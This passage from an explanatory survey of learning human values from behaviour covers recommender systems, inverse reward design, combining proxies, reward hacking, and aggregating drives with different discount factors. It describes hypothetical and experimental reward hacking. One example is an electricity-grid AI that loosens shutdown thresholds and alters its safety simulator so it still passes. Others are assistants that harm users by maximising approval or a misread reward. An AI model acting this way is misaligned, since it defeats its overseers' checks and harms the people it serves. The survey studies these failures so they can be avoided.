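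Agarwal and colleagues tested the model only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. Ranking by estimated benefit achieved the highest benefit possible in the simulation, while ranking by pull and benefit combined achieved only about half as much when the two were even mildly opposed. When both effects faded at the same rate, the estimated weights were very inaccurate. To study how different the rates had to be, they simulated about a million visits by one person, which would take 140 years at 20 visits a day. They suggest that a platform could pool data from similar people, but it would then have to know who was similar.

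Habit is a more basic problem. Someone who has opened the same app in bed every night for three years may keep doing so for months after it stops benefiting them, and the model would count this lasting tendency to return as benefit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction and that people may return even when their goals are not being met. They cite evidence that people are more likely to keep using services that benefit them, and expect that, on average, return visits are a better guide to benefit than engagement is. That seems plausible, but a service may also be so useful that people have no reason to come back, as when a video teaches someone to mend a tap or a dating app finds them a partner.

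### Clicks and stated preferences

A more direct approach is to ask people what they want and compare their answers with what they click. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm and found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The algorithm also amplified hostile tweets that made people feel worse about their political opponents.

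More recent evidence comes from Facebook's short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes large randomised surveys that ask people, while they are watching, how well a video matches their interests. They answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. Only 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier methods identified as matching someone's interests did so by that person's own account. That seems low for a company with so much behavioural data, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of randomly chosen videos would have matched. The survey question is also about interest, and people can be very interested in videos that they think are a waste of time.

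*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested whether asking people what they want leads to better feeds. Participants who were interviewed preferred the resulting feed 48 percent of the time and a baseline feed 29 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference, and had no preference in the remaining 23 percent. Other participants used a structured manual method, and their preferences were almost evenly split, with 33 percent for the new feed, 28 percent for the baseline and 37 percent neutral. The benefit of asking therefore seems to depend a good deal on how a platform asks, and even interviews often produced a feed that people did not prefer.

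Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. In a screening survey, 34 of the 38 eligible people showed a gap between the posts they said they wanted and the ones they engaged with. Twenty of those 34 then designed a feed for a fictional person. They considered these feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one that maximised engagement, and said they wanted accurate and diverse news. They also kept some entertaining posts, so they weren't trying to remove everything that appeals to the fast process. The sample was small and included only people with a gap, so the study is better evidence of how such people reason than of how large the gap usually is.

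Once people start scrolling, their behaviour can also gradually steer the feed away from their stated preferences. *Compass* (2026) presents a system that counters this by asking people about their preferences while they watch videos and continually adjusting the feed to match. The prompts are small, and people can choose how often they appear. Asking during viewing may capture judgements that people would have forgotten by the next morning, but someone in the middle of a feed is not in the best position to reflect.

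### Mistaken reflection and useful impulses

The slow process isn't always the better guide, though all these methods treat it as one. The wish for approval can influence a careful survey answer as easily as a click, so people may describe the preferences they would like others to think they have. Partly to reduce this bias, Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person. But participants then considered that person's relationships and what would be appropriate for that person to see, so their choices may reflect what they think people ought to read more than what they want themselves.

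People can also reflect sincerely and reach the wrong conclusion. De Font-Reaulx's smoker, who falsely believes that smoking is almost harmless, might endorse every cigarette after careful thought. In Milli and colleagues' study, ranking tweets by stated preference reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, which could leave them content but worse informed.

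Impulses may contain information that the slow process lacks. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say why, and in a familiar setting her unease may be more reliable than her deliberate assessment. Anna's dread of giving a talk may also be evidence about what she values, but a two-process learner would treat it only as an obstacle.

The most worrying cases arise when the slow process is itself disordered. Someone with an eating disorder may believe, after much thought, that they should eat very little, while their hunger pushes them to eat more. In the donut model, hunger would be the fast process and the resolve to eat very little would be the slow one. An assistant using this model would conclude that the person valued eating less, and would help them skip meals.

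## Inferring one objective from several poor proxies

If impulses and considered judgements can both mislead, a learner may do better to treat each as weak evidence about the objective and combine them with other observations. For someone who scrolls late at night, these might include how long they scroll, whether they complain of tiredness, and how much they would pay for a tool that limits their use. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the proxies are wrong in the same way.

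### When many weak proxies are enough

Before adding up several proxies, a learner has to put them on a common scale, for example by rescaling each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the options. Let each of k proxies have a correlation of r with the objective and q with every other proxy. If the objective is on the same scale, the sum of the proxies has a covariance of kr with it, because each proxy contributes r. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)q, with 1 from each proxy and q from each ordered pair. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the sum's correlation with the objective:

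correlation = kr / √(k + k(k − 1)q) = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

A proxy whose correlation with the objective is r = 0.3 is poor, since it accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in the objective. If several such proxies have independent errors, they correlate with each other only because each one tracks the objective, so the correlation between any two of them, q, is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they also share error, q is higher, perhaps 0.6.

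| Number of proxies | Independent errors (q = 0.09) | Shared error (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 43 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.39 |

As the number of proxies grows, the correlation between their average and the objective approaches r/√q, where r is each proxy's correlation with the objective and q is the correlation between any two proxies. If the proxies' errors are independent, q equals r², so enough poor proxies would recover the objective almost perfectly. If the proxies share error, five are already close to the limit.

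The scroller's minutes, app openings, finished videos and answered notifications probably all reflect how hard it is to put the phone down at midnight, so a fifth phone measure would add little. A proxy with different errors would add much more. Suppose complaints about tiredness also have a correlation of only 0.3 with the objective, but don't share the phone measures' errors. If the learner gives the complaints as much weight as five phone measures together, the correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.45, which is higher than any number of extra phone measures could raise it.

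### Estimating how good each proxy is

A learner can't measure r directly, because it doesn't observe the objective. But it can measure how the proxies correlate with one another, and three of them can be enough to reveal their own quality if a single common cause explains those correlations. Let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the proxies' correlations with the common cause, which statisticians call loadings. The correlation between any two proxies is then the product of their loadings. If the three observed correlations are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20:

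- λ₁λ₂ = 0.12
- λ₁λ₃ = 0.15
- λ₂λ₃ = 0.20

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives λ₁² = 0.12 × 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.09, so λ₁ is 0.3. The other loadings are then 0.4 and 0.5. With the best weights, the sum of the three proxies has a correlation of 0.62 with the common cause, compared with 0.60 for equal weights.

Loadings of −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 fit equally well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The learner therefore can't determine whether the proxies track the common cause or its opposite, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can't distinguish a person's values from their negation. Assuming that people generally complain about things that are bad for them could settle the sign, but that assumption is normative.

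The common cause may also be a shared bias. If the three proxies are all measures of phone use, their loadings may only measure how well each one tracks a craving. Three proxies provide little check on this, because a learner can usually find three loadings that fit three correlations exactly. A fourth proxy adds one unknown loading but three new correlations. If its loading were 0.6, it should correlate 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30 with the others. A correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.30 would show that the third and fourth proxies had something else in common. But a single craving that affected all four would also pass this test, so the learner needs an independent reason to think that the proxies track what the person values.

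### Inverse reward design

A programmer who writes a reward function for a robot presumably chooses one that leads to good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats this proxy as evidence about her objective rather than a definition of it.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to travel on dirt instead of grass where possible. She tests her reward function on maps with only these kinds of terrain. The robot later comes across lava, which she never thought to penalise, and drives into it.

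Let w̃ be the list of weights that Alice wrote for the features of a route, and w* the weights that describe what she really wants. The method assumes that:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the vector of average feature counts when the robot follows w̃ on the training maps, so w* · φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. This is the Boltzmann model with Alice choosing a reward function instead of an action, and β measures how well she chooses.

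To infer w* from Alice's choice, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each candidate w* by this likelihood. It has to divide exp(β × w* · φ̃) by its sum over every reward function that Alice could have written, because otherwise a candidate that gave a high reward to all behaviour would seem to explain any choice she made. Calculating the sum exactly takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan a route for every possible reward function. One shortcut is to treat φ̃ as behaviour that Alice demonstrated, with β as the number of demonstrations, and run maximum-entropy IRL on it.

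The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero. Any weight a candidate gives to lava is multiplied by zero, so Alice's reward function provides no evidence about that weight. The robot learns something about grass and dirt, which appear on the maps, but it becomes uncertain about exactly the features that Alice had no occasion to consider.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose that each step costs 1 and the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. It can take four steps, one of them across lava, or eight steps around it:

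| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximised the average would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it goes around the lava. The same rule would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

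In simulations, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. The method also helped when a robot had two sensors that always agreed on the training maps. On the new maps, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. Alice's reward function relied on one sensor, but relying on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected. The problem was much harder when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target.

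### Asking better questions

A designer's final reward function shows what she thinks is best in the training environment, but little about how she ranks the other options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an assistant that buys flights for Alice. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available. She doesn't notice that she has set no penalty for overnight flights, and the next time the assistant books one.

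They solve this by asking Alice to choose between reward functions that lead to second-best behaviour. Both reward functions in one pair ignore layovers, so one leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the second, so the assistant can infer that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. To find useful questions, the assistant calculates how much it expects each one to reduce its uncertainty about her true reward function. It subtracts any uncertainty that comes only from Alice being likely to answer at random.

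In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results substantially. The simulated designers answered exactly as the learner's model predicted, which real people wouldn't. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning.

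A designer who wants one reward function to work in every environment often finds that fixing the behaviour in one breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy reward function for each environment. They then multiply the likelihoods of these proxies to infer the objective they have in common.

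Ratner and colleagues tested this on navigation in small grid worlds and on motion planning for a robot arm. Across the two tasks, people who wrote a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4 percent less time on average than when they had to write one for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and it mostly disappeared when every environment contained all of them. In the grid worlds, participants were shown the correct path and asked to reproduce it by adjusting sliders. The study is therefore good evidence that dividing the job makes it easier to write down a known objective, but participants didn't have to work out what they valued.

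Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer's errors are independent across environments. If each of five reward functions makes one hypothesis three times as likely as another, the combined odds are 3⁵, or 243 to 1. But if the designer makes the same mistake all five times, she has provided only one piece of evidence, and the odds should still be 3 to 1.

### When the proxies conflict

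Combining two sources of evidence is harder when each strongly supports a different conclusion. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say it to impress her friends, or eat cake in moments of weakness. At least one source must be misleading, and the learner doesn't know which.

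Multiplying the likelihoods can then give absurd results. Suppose Alice's words have a likelihood of 0.99 if she wants toast, 0.01 if she wants pasta and 0.00001 if she wants cake, and her behaviour has the same likelihoods with toast and cake swapped. The product is 0.0001 for pasta and about 0.00001 for each of the others. A learner that initially considered all three equally likely would become 83 percent confident that Alice wants pasta, which neither source supports.

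Averaging the two reward functions avoids this problem but hides the disagreement. For instance, a traveller says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. Her options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. If the reward function inferred from her statement gives an hour nine times the weight of a dollar, and the one inferred from her bookings does the reverse, the average weighs them equally and picks the $2 flight. That may be a sensible compromise, but the assistant would buy it without recognising that it should ask her first.

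Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose an algorithm called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which produces a range of reward functions between the two sources:

1. Pick a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour in which a share b comes from an agent that follows the first reward function, and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
3. Use a version of maximum-entropy IRL to find a single reward function that explains the whole set.
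4. Repeat these steps to build up a distribution of reward functions.

Every reward function in this distribution leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the behaviours the two sources lead to. Following any of them therefore does at least as well, by the true objective, as following the worse of the two sources. And if both sources lead a household robot to use soap when it washes dishes, every reward function in the distribution does too, so the robot doesn't need to ask whether to use soap.

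MIRD-IF, a variant of MIRD, allows for each source being wrong about some features and right about others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a simulated kitchen, where the agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. It couldn't undo any of these steps. They penalised it for actions that would prevent it from satisfying other reward functions that its algorithm treated as possible. One source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, since neither source would have led it to make pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both strong preferences might be wrong and pasta might be best.

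MIRD achieves more when the sources are reasonably good, but MIRD-IF is safer when they aren't. In another test, where one source rewarded only cake and the other only toast, both algorithms were better than the alternatives at stopping the stronger reward from overwhelming the weaker one. But they sometimes did nothing when making dough would have been useful for either food.

These results come from one small artificial environment. MIRD also relies on disagreement between its sources to reveal that something is wrong. If Alice says she wants toast and also eats it, but does both to impress her friends, the two sources agree, so the algorithm will infer that she wants toast.

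### Separating a goal from people's styles

People who share a goal often pursue it differently. Tennis players all want to win, but some rush to the net and others wait at the baseline. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, model each style's reward function as:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

R₀ is the reward for the task, which everyone shares, Sᵢ is the extra reward for style i, and αᵢ is how much that style matters. A neural network represents each part. The method fits all of them jointly to the demonstrations and penalises large values of Sᵢ, so whatever the styles have in common tends to end up in R₀. The penalty reflects an assumption that everyone puts the task before their own style.

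In one simulation, the task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the demonstrations came in 20 styles that differed in details such as which way the pole leaned. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one. Fu's method, which fitted one reward function to all the demonstrations, achieved 0.51 because it mixed up the task with some of the styles. In a second simulation, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling, and the correlations were 0.943 for the learned task reward and 0.89 for Fu's method. The improvement was larger in the task with more styles, as we might expect if each new style helps show what all the styles have in common.

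Chen and colleagues also had ten people guide a robot arm through three kinds of table tennis stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each, the robot hit 83 percent of the balls fed to it. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 percent. The researchers labelled every demonstration with its style, which would be difficult to do for ordinary behaviour.

A learner could apply the same idea to one person by treating moods or circumstances as styles and looking for what stays constant. This might separate someone's lasting goals from their bad days. But if a craving is present in every mood, the method will include it in R₀ as part of the goal.

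### Drives have no designer who knows the objective

Inverse reward design works because Alice knows, at least implicitly, what she wants, and chooses a proxy that serves it well. This assumption fails for innate drives. Evolution selected them for their effects on reproduction, so a learner working backwards from hunger or fear would infer what promotes fitness, not what the person values. It is no safer for most learned drives. If innate rewards created someone's urge to check their phone, the urge is evidence of what was once rewarding, which they may not endorse.

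The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. The same process shaped many drives for the same environments, so one modern invention can mislead several of them together. For example, a social media feed can appeal to curiosity, the wish for approval and the fear of being left out. A learner that treated these as three independent pieces of evidence that people value scrolling would be overconfident.

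A drive is probably more trustworthy in conditions like the ones it developed in, so a learner should be less certain about what it implies elsewhere. Thirst is a good guide to how much water most people need, but a taste for sugar was probably a better guide to what to eat before supermarkets made sugar easy to get.

Inverse reward design also applies to rules people deliberately make for themselves. The owner of the smart pantry used to have a rule of buying only a few small bags of Doritos. She made that rule with some knowledge of her own values, for a kitchen that didn't restock itself. A learner that took this into account could infer that she wanted to limit how much she ate, and that the rule stopped working once the pantry did the shopping.

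### When a good proxy becomes a bad target

Even a proxy that correlates very well with the objective can be dangerous to maximise. Suppose the employee who accepts too many invitations usually has either a good evening, worth 1 both in approval and by her own values, or an equally common bad one, worth −1 by both measures. But one evening in a thousand, she meets flatterers who praise her lavishly to borrow money. That evening is worth 5 in approval and −5 by her own values.

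Across her evenings, approval correlates at 0.95 with what she values, but an assistant that maximised approval would send her to the flatterers every night. The correlation is high because she rarely meets them, so it is almost no evidence about what would happen if she met them often.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this dependence on circumstances into its definitions. A proxy is correlated with the true reward only relative to a base policy, meaning the usual way of behaving, and only across the situations and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy would. In the paper's traffic example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a system that maximised average speed did worse by the true objective than typical human drivers.

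A simple safeguard is to penalise the assistant for moving too far from the usual behaviour. With one common penalty, the probability of each kind of evening becomes proportional to its usual probability multiplied by exp(λ × approval), where λ is how hard the assistant optimises:

| λ | Chance of flatterers | Average approval | Average worth by her own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.005 | −0.005 |
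| 0.7 | 2.6% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 85% | 4.41 | −4.13 |

A little optimisation for approval helps because it mostly works by giving her more good evenings. Beyond some point, approval keeps rising while her real benefit falls. The assistant can't find that point by monitoring approval, so it needs other evidence of how she is doing.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can provide about the true objective, some proxy, optimised to the right level, does better than acting with no information.

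Their main result concerns what happens without such a limit, when the designer fixes in advance an objective that judges only outcomes. A robot that knows nothing about the world or its objective will probably just fall over, which does little harm. A robot that understands the world extremely well and pursues an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. In their example, an AI system manages an electricity grid, and the proxy rewards it for avoiding outages and passing safety simulations. A highly skilled system could cause a disaster by loosening the thresholds for protective shutdowns to reduce outages, then altering the simulator so that it still passed.

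They ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and knowing about one provides no information about any other. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, p the probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and v the required chance of ending up with a safe one. The proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

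(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The bound includes the factor 1/p because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify many alternatives. If s is 1 percent, p is one in a million and v is one half, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The requirement becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than this. For a software agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

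The theorem's weakest assumption is that outcomes provide no information about one another. Someone who doesn't want their house to burn down almost certainly doesn't want it to flood either. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward and argue that the number of groups needed could still be enormous. The number depends on how widely human values generalise, a question they leave largely to future work. A learner with a good prior over what people value might need much less information than the theorem suggests.

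The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that keeps updating its objective. The employee's assistant, for example, could notice that the first evening with the flatterers was unusual and ask her about it before arranging a second. Marklund and colleagues consider this kind of continual learning a promising alternative to limiting what AI systems can do.

A learner that can't ask could plan for the worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that considers every reward function with a given correlation to the proxy and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. In several environments, it consistently did better in the worst case than an earlier method that only penalised departures from usual behaviour. Worst-case planning would protect the employee, since her ordinary evenings don't rule out that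 the flatterers are very bad for her. Adding more proxies would protect her only if some of them counted against the flatterers, and the learner would have very few evenings from which to find out.

### Reading a promising feeling as a reward

Some proxies measure the wrong thing. If Sotala is right that feelings carry the brain's estimates of how good a situation is, they reflect what the person expects to follow as well as what is happening now. A learner that treats such a feeling as an immediate reward will conclude that the person values a situation for itself, even when they value it only for what it leads to.

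*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with only three situations to show that even slightly confusing means with ends can have severe consequences. In a version of this example, a novelist spends an average of 100 uneventful weeks, worth 0 each, before she has a book ready to proofread. Proofreading takes a week and is worth −1 because she finds it tedious. Publication takes another week and is worth 20, after which she starts again. Each cycle lasts 102 weeks on average and brings a total of 19, or about 0.19 a week.

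She also feels excited while proofreading, because publication is close. Suppose that a learner assigns this excitement a reward of 1, a twentieth of the value of publication. Under this reward, publishing as usual averages (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 a week, while proofreading forever averages 1. An assistant that maximised this reward would therefore keep finding more for her to correct. Her true average would be −1 a week, the lowest possible under any policy.

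The same thing happens for any fixed degree of confusion if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. The example is deliberately extreme, but something similar has happened in practice. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's choices between short clips. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to an important key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

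When nobody reaches the key in either of two clips, people tend to prefer the clip that ends closer to it. Because the learner is built on the assumption that people judge a clip only by the rewards that occur in it, it can fit this preference only by assigning a reward to being near the key.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a different model of choice in 2024, in which people judge a clip by:

rewards during the clip + V(final situation)

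V is the person's estimate of the rewards still to come. The learner infers both V and the reward function from the person's choices, so it can learn that the top of the ladder is promising without being rewarding. The clips need to start in different places, because comparing clips with the same starting point can't show how much of the total belongs in V. Potential shaping is hard to detect for the same reason. V also depends on what the person believes will happen next. If the novelist wrongly expected her book to fail, she might feel no excitement while proofreading, even though she valued publication as much as ever.

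## Whether several drives can be summed into one coherent objective

Inverse reward design and similar methods treat proxies as evidence about an objective that already exists. But if drives are part of what a person values, a learner has to build the objective out of them. The simplest way is to weight each drive and add up the results, as the models of walking and of the employee's evenings did. A theorem from economics seems to show that any coherent combination must take this form. However, a weighted sum can be inconsistent over time when some drives are more impatient than others, as hunger seems to be compared with ambition.

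### What coherence requires

The standard account of coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on decisions under uncertainty. Their axioms apply to preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bowling and colleagues explain them with the help of fruit and chocolate:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
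- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if someone ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as a banana for certain.

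If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is very different from the older idea of utility as pleasure, because the numbers only represent preferences the person already has.

A person who acts over many days also needs dynamic consistency, meaning that the plan they prefer today for tomorrow is still the one they prefer when tomorrow comes. Alice, who kept expecting to start her paper the next day, lacked it.

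### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used the four axioms to study how the preferences of several people could combine into one ranking for the group. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that the individual preferences could also be one person's competing interests. Applied to drives, the theorem has two conditions. Each drive and the person as a whole must satisfy the four axioms. And whenever every drive is indifferent between two prospects, the whole person must be too, a condition known as Pareto indifference. The value of a prospect p is then:

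V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + …

Here Vᵢ(p) is the prospect's value according to drive i, wᵢ is that drive's weight, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The employee's evenings show why the drives have to be combined as a sum. An evening at a dinner scores 3 for approval and 0 for rest, and an evening at home scores 0 and 3. If she tosses a coin to decide, each drive's average score is 1.5. Suppose that phoning a colleague from the sofa also scores 1.5 on each drive. The coin toss and the call are then equal on both drives, so she must be indifferent between them, and the call's overall value must be halfway between those of the dinner and the evening at home. Scoring each evening by the lower of its two scores would break the requirement that she be indifferent. The call would get 1.5 and the other two evenings 0, so she would prefer the call to the coin toss even though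 they are equal on both drives.

That preference doesn't seem unreasonable, since the coin toss always leaves one drive with nothing. Pareto indifference is a stronger requirement than it first appears, because it rules out caring about balance for its own sake.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, her best option is going to the dinner for an hour, which is worth 2 to each drive. If approval has four times the weight of rest, she should stay all evening. Both rankings are coherent. Some weights could also be negative, as for someone who wants the opposite of whatever their spite favours, unless we require that the whole person never opposes a preference that all the drives share.

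Every drive must also use the same probabilities, but fear of flying may work as if crashes were common. A learner could recalculate a flight's value to that drive using realistic odds, which Pitis considers justifiable, but it would then be adding up corrected drives rather than the ones the person feels.

### Work, play and impatience

Pitis imagines an agent that chooses at each step, say each day, between work and play. Play pays 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares much less about future play than about playing now. Work pays 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits arrive later anyway. If both drives have a weight of 1, the totals are:

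| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. (Working once and then always playing would be worse still, at 0.80, but no plan that begins with a day of play is worse than endless play.)

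Today, play beats work by 0.5 to 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so work wins. But when tomorrow arrives, the values are 0.5 and 0.3 again, so play wins. Alice procrastinated because she discounted a single reward hyperbolically, whereas in Pitis's example each drive alone would give consistent preferences over time, and the inconsistency comes entirely from adding them.

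A smaller weight on play would fix this example, but Pitis proves that there is no general solution. If the drives can have any discount factors and each has some influence, no combined ranking can satisfy the four axioms, Pareto indifference, and dynamic consistency all at once.

The proof compares pairs of future plans. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, only the work drive can make the agent prefer one of them. The agent's preference must therefore weaken with delay at the same rate as that drive's, keeping 0.9 of its strength each day. By the same reasoning, if the plans are equally good for work but not for play, the agent's preference must keep 0.5 of its strength each day. One discount factor can't be both 0.9 and 0.5. This contradiction wouldn't arise if both drives had the same discount factor.

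Pitis's way out is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step:

new weight = old weight × (the drive's discount factor / the agent's discount factor)

Suppose both weights start at 1 and the agent's own discount factor is 1. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned. The combined reward is no longer Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the current situation and action. But the agent only has to remember one extra number for each drive, rather than its whole history.

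This makes the agent consistent by letting its first-day preferences override those of every later day. By the eleventh day, the weight of play relative to work is only 0.3 percent of its starting value, even if the agent enjoys play as much as ever. There is no obvious reason to favour the first day, which may just be when somebody started the calculation. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle long-term plans.

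Pitis proposes a compromise, historical discounting, which blends the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. In one numerical example, the agent gradually loses its taste for constant play and comes to value playing once every ten days. If it ignores its past weights, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by its first-day preferences. If the inherited weights make up 90 percent of the blend, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. Following the first-day preferences forever is worth 3.200, so the blend takes later preferences into account while losing only about 3 percent of that value.

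Pitis also raises the possibility that one objective discount factor applies to every drive. If hunger's steeper discounting is a bias, a learner could correct it before adding hunger to the other drives, and the impossibility would no longer arise. But deciding how much each drive should discount the future requires a normative assumption.

### What an observer would infer

A learner that fits a single reward function to this agent will see it play every day. Today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so the learner can only conclude that the agent prefers play. Even if the learner knew the exact daily amounts, 0.5 and 0.3, it would still rank the long-term plans wrongly. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both, endless play is worth 5 and endless work 3, and no other shared discount factor reverses the order. By the agent's own summed drives, however, endless work is worth three times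 as much as endless play. If the agent asked an assistant with this reward function to plan its next year, the assistant would schedule no work.

Observing the agent's choices about the future would be more informative than observing more days of play. If someone offered the agent a binding decision about tomorrow, it would choose work. No single reward function with an ordinary discount factor can explain why it chooses play for today and work for tomorrow when nothing else has changed. People make similar choices when they set limits on their own future phone use. A learner could then estimate a separate discount factor for each drive, as Zhang and colleagues did for walkers. It would still have to decide whether to help the agent carry out the first day's plan or one that gives later days more weight.

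### Goals that no ordinary reward function can express

Even equally patient drives may not combine by addition. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies which goals an ordinary, Markovian reward function can express. It counts a goal as expressed only if the reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. The full ranking matters, rather than only the top choice, because a system in a complicated environment will rarely find the best policy and needs to know which of the others are better.

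By this standard, they prove that a reward function can express a rule for combining several drives only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from a few special cases, this excludes:

- strict priority, as for someone who would never betray a friend for any amount of fun
- a floor, as for someone who wants as much approval as possible without falling below a certain level of rest
- balance, as for someone who tries to improve whichever of work, family and health is going worst
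- thresholds, as for someone who wants as many parts of their life as possible to be good enough

Summing drives into one objective can fail when a person wants to balance them. If someone can give each evening to either work or family, the right choice may depend on which has had less of their time so far. But any ordinary reward function has at least one optimal policy that doesn't depend on the past.

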